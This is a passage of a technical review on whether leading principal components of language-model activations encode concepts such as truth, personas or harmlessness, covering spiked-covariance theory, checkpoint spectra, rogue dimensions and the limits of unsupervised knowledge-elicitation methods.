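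The pattern appeared in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. It also held across layers, although the larger OLMo-2 model seemed to begin further rounds of expansion and compression late in training.

Li and colleagues found that the eigenvalues decline gradually, following a power law, much as they did in Johnstone's speech data, so these spectra don't look like one spike above flat noise. A single spike would also barely change their summary numbers. In 4,096 dimensions, a spike with λ = 15 lowers the effective rank only from 4,096 to about 4,067, so changes of two- or threefold must involve many directions at once.

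The timing is hard to explain by a growing spike alone. In small models that He and colleagues trained on Pythia's data, the learning rate ramped up over 1,430 steps. If Pythia-6.9B followed the same schedule, its collapse onto a few directions ended well before step 4,000, when the students were still failing. The students would have begun to improve while the variance was spreading out, or later. The spiked model treats λ as a fixed property of the data, so the theory makes no prediction about these phases. But if the activations are treated as the data, λ changes from one checkpoint to the next.

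Li and colleagues also correlated the spectrum with accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For Pythia-6.9B, the correlation was 0.84 with the decay exponent and −0.89 with the effective rank. The squares of these correlations, 0.70 and 0.78, are within the range that Yao and colleagues obtained with probes. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that many quantities that change over pre-training will correlate with performance. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

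Their ablation is harder to reconcile with the idea that the top direction carries the information needed for the task. The fully trained Pythia-6.9B scored 89.6 per cent on SciQ. It scored 89.3 per cent with its top ten directions removed and 20.2 per cent with only those ten kept, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Harmlessness could depend on the top directions even if accuracy on science questions doesn't, but nobody has shown this for the checkpoints in the student experiments.

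A toy model in the same paper, with linear features and a softmax output trained with cross-entropy, suggests what causes the phases. Strong directions grow faster than weak ones, as in power iteration, and frequent words are learned before rare ones. All three phases appear only if some words are much more common than others and the representation has fewer dimensions than there are words. The compression phase disappears when squared error replaces cross-entropy. Word frequencies shape the dominant directions in this model, so a large eigenvalue does not necessarily correspond to a concept such as harmlessness.

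### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A direct test would compute the covariance of each checkpoint's activations on unlabelled dialogues and take its top eigenvector as v̂. A probe fitted to many true labels would give an estimate of v*. The inner product of these two vectors estimates ρ times the overlap, a quantity that sets the student's starting point in the theory. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions would typically have an inner product of about 0.016, so even modest alignment should be visible.

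Estimating λ requires a noise level. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Marčenko–Pastur distribution as the reference for noise and treats eigenvalues beyond its edge as signal. With Li and colleagues' sample of 15,000 sequences in 4,096 dimensions, this method could detect spikes stronger than about 0.52. It works less well if the eigenvalues decline gradually, because there is no flat noise level to compare them with. The study also describes the outlying eigenvalues as task-relevant, which unlabelled activations can't establish.

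The rival explanations then make different predictions.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The top direction is aligned with the concept | Remove the top few directions, then train the student | The student loses most of its advantage |
| Useful features are spread over many directions | The same | The student hardly changes |
| Early students have had less training than the supervisor | Use a supervisor with equal training compute | The early failure shrinks or disappears |
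| Early models can't learn the task at all | Plot the ceiling models | They fail at the same checkpoints |
| Probe and student accuracy only share a trend | Correlate their changes between checkpoints | The correlation largely disappears |

All of these tests could use existing checkpoints, but they would not show whether the spectrum causes the improvement. Testing that requires changing pre-training itself. He et al. did this for the readout by training models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and narrowed the gap between probes and outputs sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

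An equivalent test of the spiked model would change how strongly a concept varies in the pre-training text and check whether students overtake their supervisor at a different step. Pythia suits this test because its training data and their order are public. Biderman and colleagues have already run an experiment of this kind. They retrained models with mostly feminine pronouns in the last 7 or 21 per cent of training, which reduced gender bias on their target benchmark.

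## Whether high-variance directions in deep networks carry concepts

Yao and colleagues interpret the spike v as the "dominant latent concept extracted during pre-training". If that is right, a high task alignment ρ should be common in real networks. Several groups have examined the leading principal components of trained language models, and the results depend heavily on the input texts.

### Truth in curated statements

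Marks and Tegmark (2023) report the best-known evidence that high-variance directions carry concepts in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and applied PCA to the activations, usually at the full stop that ends the statement. In the two larger models, true and false statements separated in the top two components, even though PCA uses no labels.

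The choice of statements strongly influenced this. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs has some feature, and the feature shifts the activations by a vector of length Δ. The feature then adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance along that vector. This is Δ²/4 if half the inputs have the feature and zero if all or none do. Whoever picks the inputs sets p for every feature, and so partly decides which direction has the most variance.

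Marks and Tegmark used this freedom to give each dataset one topic and one sentence template, so that topic and structure add almost nothing to the variance. They compared only numbers between 51 and 99, because the size of the numbers dominated the top components when the range started at one. They also drew countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in true statements, so that statements ending in "China" weren't more likely to be true. Even so, when they took activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty".

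The separation therefore shows that truth shifts the activations considerably, but truth may not be the top direction in ordinary text, where topic, style and length also vary.

The top direction may also mix truth with how closely the words in a statement are associated. "The city of Beijing is in China" is true, and its two place names are closely associated. Adding "not" makes the statement false, but the names are still closely associated. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false city statements separated along one direction for ordinary statements and the opposite direction for negated ones. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular and finally aligned.

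Marks and Tegmark suggest that association dominates at first and truth later, and a short calculation supports this. If truth shifts the activations by a vector t and association shifts them by a perpendicular vector a, then true and false statements differ by t + a in the ordinary dataset and t − a in the negated one. The cosine of the angle between these two differences is (|t|² − |a|²)/(|t|² + |a|²).

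| Size of the two shifts | Cosine between the two directions | Alignment of t + a with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Association three times as large | −0.8 | 0.32 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.71 |
| Truth three times as large | 0.8 | 0.95 |

Pooling the two datasets removes the correlation between truth and association, so PCA no longer merges them. PCA then ranks them by variance, so truth comes first only if its shift is larger.

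Marks and Tegmark also trained probes with labels. In the larger models, probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95 per cent accuracy, so the direction is not specific to one topic. They also added probe directions to the activations of false statements to test whether the model would treat the statements as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 a complete switch, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.81 in the largest model. But a direction that separates likely from unlikely text, learned without truth labels, scored 0.68. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for these vocabulary statements, so the test can't cleanly separate the effect of truth from that of probability.

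*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes curation further by using pairs of statements that differ only in whether the completion is correct. It takes the dominant direction of the differences between their activations, which cancels everything the two statements share. The direction barely changes when every difference is rescaled to the same length (the cosines are between 0.966 and 0.984), so a few large differences do not explain it. The paper does not call the dataset's construction unsupervised, because writing such a pair requires knowing which completion is true. Most of the positive results have the same limitation to a lesser degree. The algorithm receives no labels, but the person who chose the data has already supplied much of the same information.

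### Personas in the leading components

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main ways a model's character can vary. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each role. After discarding out-of-character responses, they averaged the activations to get one or two vectors per role, depending on how fully the model had adopted it, and ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors.

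The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles that resemble the models' default assistant persona. The roles had nearly the same positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components matched less closely, and Gemma's third component was almost perpendicular to those of the other two models.

Lu and colleagues also computed a direction from known categories by subtracting the average role vector from the average default response. In the middle layer of each model, this direction had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component. The checkpoint experiments lacked this kind of comparison between a top direction and a labelled concept. A cosine of 0.71 is far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Lu and colleagues recommend using the labelled direction for other models because the first component may not match it there.

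Averaging probably contributed a lot to this spike. If the responses were independent, averaging 1,200 of them would divide the noise variance by 1,200. A direction whose variance between roles is 1 per cent of the noise variance in a single response would then have 12 times the variance of the remaining noise. The true gain is smaller, because responses share prompts and some were discarded. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, without this averaging, the persona components together explained 19 to 34 per cent of the variance. Lu and colleagues think the rest reflects content and syntax.

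The components were nearly identical in Gemma's base model, which suggests they come from pre-training. However, the base model was given responses that the instruction-tuned model had generated, so the text already contained the differences between roles.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for 385 personality traits. The first component explains 37 per cent of the variance and concerns intellectual refinement and competence, while the second explains 22 per cent and concerns interpersonal warmth. In 1968, psychologists had found a social axis and an intellectual axis in people's judgments of trait words. For 385 vectors in 3,584 dimensions, noise would give the top component only about 0.5 per cent of the variance, so the structure is real. But every input to this PCA was a personality trait, so the leading components would almost inevitably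 concern personality.

### Rogue dimensions and word frequency

Older studies of ordinary text are less favourable. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four language models from 2018 and 2019. They began with anisotropy, the tendency of the vectors for any two words to point in similar directions. In one late layer of XLNet, the average cosine similarity between random words was 0.98, and one of the 768 coordinates accounted for over 99 per cent of that similarity. In the other models, between one and three coordinates accounted for most of the similarity in the most anisotropic layers. Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions.

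Anisotropy comes largely from a large mean, whereas the covariance measures variation around the mean, so anisotropy alone does not imply a spike. In XLNet's final layer, the main rogue coordinate averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Power iteration on uncentered data would converge to this coordinate almost immediately, because its average square is at least 32,400, compared with about 0.6 for a typical coordinate.

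Subtracting the mean doesn't solve the problem, because rogue dimensions also have unusually high variance, especially in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. They respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero hardly changed the words those two models predicted, but it had a larger effect in BERT.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation largely fixed the similarity measure. This shrinks a spike that lies along one coordinate but has little effect on one spread over hundreds. The similarities between word vectors then agreed better with human judgments in nearly every layer, so the models had already represented meaning in directions with less variance. Similarly, PCA in the earlier example copied one very noisy coordinate and missed the shared signal.

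Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, had found something similar in word2vec and GloVe, another method that gives each word a fixed vector. They subtracted the mean and removed the top three principal components from word2vec and the top two from GloVe. Agreement with human similarity ratings rose by an average of 1.7 points over seven datasets, although GloVe's score fell on one of them. The removed components partly encoded how common each word was. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) gives the rationale for removing them, which is that a word's frequency is arguably unrelated to its meaning.

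This seems to conflict with the work of Karkada and colleagues, who found that the top components of their word embeddings corresponded to names, government and geography. Vocabulary size may explain part of the difference. Karkada and colleagues used 10,000 words, while the word2vec vectors that Mu and Viswanath used cover 3 million, whose frequencies vary far more. Frequency also has a low ρ only for tasks about meaning. It is a useful concept for some other tasks, such as deciding which words a learner of English should study first.

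Removing components brought modest gains, so the evidence shows that the top directions were unhelpful for similarity, not that they ruined it. More recently, removing the top ten directions from Pythia-6.9B barely changed its accuracy on science questions, which is further evidence that directions can have high variance without being useful.

### Searching for what a model knows

Unsupervised methods for finding what a model believes depend on the top direction being the one that represents those beliefs. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS turns each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and trains a linear probe to assign each text a probability of being true. The loss is low if the two probabilities sum to 1 and are not close to one half. The hope was that few features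 other than truth would meet both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question. Let h be 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the others. A probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability of h and the "No" text a probability of 1 − h is always consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish truth from other features, and which one the probe learns depends on other factors, such as how prominent each feature is. The paper also cites an analysis in which PCA on the differences between paired activations was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS.

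Their experiments, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, tested whether unsupervised methods could tell positive film reviews from negative ones when the prompts contained distractions. Without a distraction, the methods did well. When half the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, because PCA and many of the CCS probes had learned which word was present. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion.

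The spiked model describes these failures well. If sentiment contributes a spike of strength 3 and the random word a perpendicular spike of strength 4, the top direction is the word's, and its alignment ρ with sentiment is zero. With limited data, v̂ is a mixture of the two directions, and more data removes the useful sentiment part. Plots of the top three components still show both groupings, but PCA ranks the word above sentiment, which is the wrong order for this task.

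Surprisingly, the random word appears in the differences even though both texts in a pair contain it. If it only added a fixed vector to the activations, subtraction would cancel it, so the word must also change how the model represents the answer that comes before it. Pairing inputs therefore removes some distractions but not all.

One objection is that the experimenters planted these features and made them prominent. The prompt about Alice says that everyone copies her answers, and an instruction-tuned model needed her opinion repeated several times before the result was as clear. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and more methods. On mathematics problems, they marked one of two solutions at random by adding a character who agreed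 with it, adding punctuation or changing its tense. The agreeing character was the most prominent feature and the tense the least, and performance fell for the most prominent ones. This suggests that a distraction has to be prominent to reduce performance much.

They also used features already in the data. In one dataset, each political statement has a label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. In a dataset of online comments, toxicity was the competing feature. The tests favored the methods in one respect, because Canavan and colleagues used the true labels to choose the sign of each unsupervised probe.

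Their experiments with unbalanced data raise a different difficulty. If 99 per cent of the training examples are safe and 1 per cent are malicious, the formula p(1 − p)Δ² gives a spike of about 0.01Δ², compared with 0.25Δ² for a balanced set. This is 25 times weaker, even though the model represents the concept equally well. The limitation is serious because rare failures are often the ones people most want to detect.

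A natural remedy is to keep several leading directions and use a few labels to choose among them. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several unsupervised predictors, and mixing unsupervised training with labels from easier tasks. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably.

### How a spike passes through random layers

These studies measure activations deep inside a network, whereas the spiked model places the spike in the input. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, work out how a spike in the input passes through the layers when the weights are random. They study the matrix of inner products between the features of n examples. Its top eigenvector gives each example's projection onto the leading direction of the features.

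The nonlinearity in each layer weakens a spike. If the activation function has average slope b and its outputs have variance 1, a spike's eigenvalue m becomes b²m + 1 − b², so the amount by which it exceeds 1 shrinks by a factor of b². For tanh, rescaled to output variance 1, b² is about 0.93, and ten very wide layers would roughly halve the excess.

The limited width of the layer also adds noise. Each hidden unit has its own random weights and acts like one random sample, so detecting the spike is the same problem as in PCA, with the width in place of the number of samples and the number of examples, n, in place of the dimension. Suppose the input has a spike of strength 3 and its other eigenvalues all equal 1. After tanh, the strength is 2.79. By the overlap formula for PCA, a layer with as many units as examples gives an overlap of 0.80 with the original spike, and a layer ten times as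 wide gives 0.98.

Wang and colleagues prove that in a random network, alignment with the input's spike can only fall with depth. A spike that drops below the threshold at one layer does not reappear in later layers. If the activation has no linear part (b = 0), spikes of fixed strength do not pass through the network.

The theorem also assumes that the second derivative of the activation averages to zero, as it does for tanh. Without this assumption, a layer can produce outlier eigenvalues even when the input has no structure. A large eigenvalue in a deep network may therefore reflect only the network's architecture.

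### How training adds a spike

In a simulation with two-class data, Wang and colleagues found that 50 steps of gradient descent could reverse the effect of depth, so that later layers aligned better with the classes than earlier ones. They also exactly analyse the simpler case of a two-layer network trained for a few steps on inputs with no spike. Training changes the first-layer weights approximately along one direction, which is the average of y times x over the training examples. If the steps are large enough, this produces a spike in the features of new data, and the spike correlates with the labels.

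The strength of this spike and its relevance can move in opposite directions. With labels of variance 1 before noise, the squared length of the average is

b*² + (d/n)(1 + σ²),

where b* is the average slope of the label function and σ² is the variance of the label noise. Only the first term comes from the concept. With n = d and b*² = 0.93, raising σ² from 0 to 1 increases the squared length from 1.93 to 2.93, but the alignment with the concept falls from 0.69 to 0.56. Noisier labels therefore make the new spike easier to detect and less useful. The theorem also requires b* to be non-zero, so it doesn't cover concepts with an information exponent of 3.

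*Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) studies labels with no linear trend. The data form four clusters at the ends of two perpendicular lines, and a cluster's label depends only on which line it is on. In the main example, with 5,000 inputs in 15,000 dimensions, each line is a spike with λ = 18, about ten times the detection threshold. After one random layer, the top two components still show all four clusters clearly. But neither component correlates with the labels, because each class is symmetric about the centre, and a linear classifier on the features fails.

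Here the high-variance directions contain all the information needed for the task, since comparing the squares of the two scores would separate the classes. A linear probe would miss this information, just as PCA misses the second factor that some nonlinear autoencoders can find.

Cranston and colleagues identify three changes that can each produce an outlying eigenvalue aligned with the labels:

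- a much stronger signal;
- a number of samples proportional to d²;
- weights that already contain a suitable direction from earlier training.

They also observed the effect of earlier training in a network pre-trained on a two-class image dataset, although the theorem adds the direction to random weights by hand. All three changes require an activation whose second derivative has a nonzero average, which rules out tanh. Wang and colleagues excluded such activations because they can also create meaningless outliers. The same property can therefore produce both informative and uninformative spikes, and it's impossible to tell which kind has appeared from the eigenvalues alone.

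### Where real networks depart from the model

Real activations have many spikes, and these are often correlated. If two concepts have equal strength λ and the cosine between their directions is 0.5, PCA returns their sum and their difference, with strengths of 1.5λ and 0.5λ. The top component therefore mixes the two concepts, with a cosine of 0.87 to each. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds three perpendicular directions in Llama-2 that together encode whether a statement is true and whether it contains a negation. In the persona study, explaining 70 per cent of the variance took 4 to 19 components. A learner that keeps only v̂ would lose much of this structure.

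The spectrum may also lack a clean noise edge. The word vectors that Mu and Viswanath studied come fairly close to the model, since about ten of their 300 directions stand out and the rest have roughly equal variance. The power-law spectra of Pythia and OLMo-2 have no such floor, so there is no single detection threshold. How well PCA resolves a direction depends on how close its eigenvalue is to its neighbours. By a standard approximation for Gaussian data, sampling error mixes eigenvectors i and j with a squared overlap of about

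m_i m_j / (n(m_i − m_j)²),

where m_i and m_j are their eigenvalues. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, this comes to i(i + 1)/n for neighbouring directions. With 15,000 samples it is about 0.7 per cent for the tenth direction and 67 per cent for the hundredth, which PCA therefore can't separate from its neighbours. A concept that ranks low in variance needs far more data, roughly in proportion to the square of its rank.

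The third departure is that features change during training, which may also be why probe accuracy rises between early checkpoints. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network memorized individual facts within a few steps. Much later, its activations began to separate true statements from false ones along a linear direction, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

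In this experiment, the network built the truth direction from memorized facts, because knowing whether one statement is true helps to predict the next. PCA on the input would not have found this direction. In the spiked model, a learner finds a direction because the data already vary along it, whereas here the variance arose because the concept was useful for prediction. If language models learn most of their concepts this way, a concept's usefulness for predicting text may be a better guide to whether pre-training will find it than the variance of the raw data along any direction.
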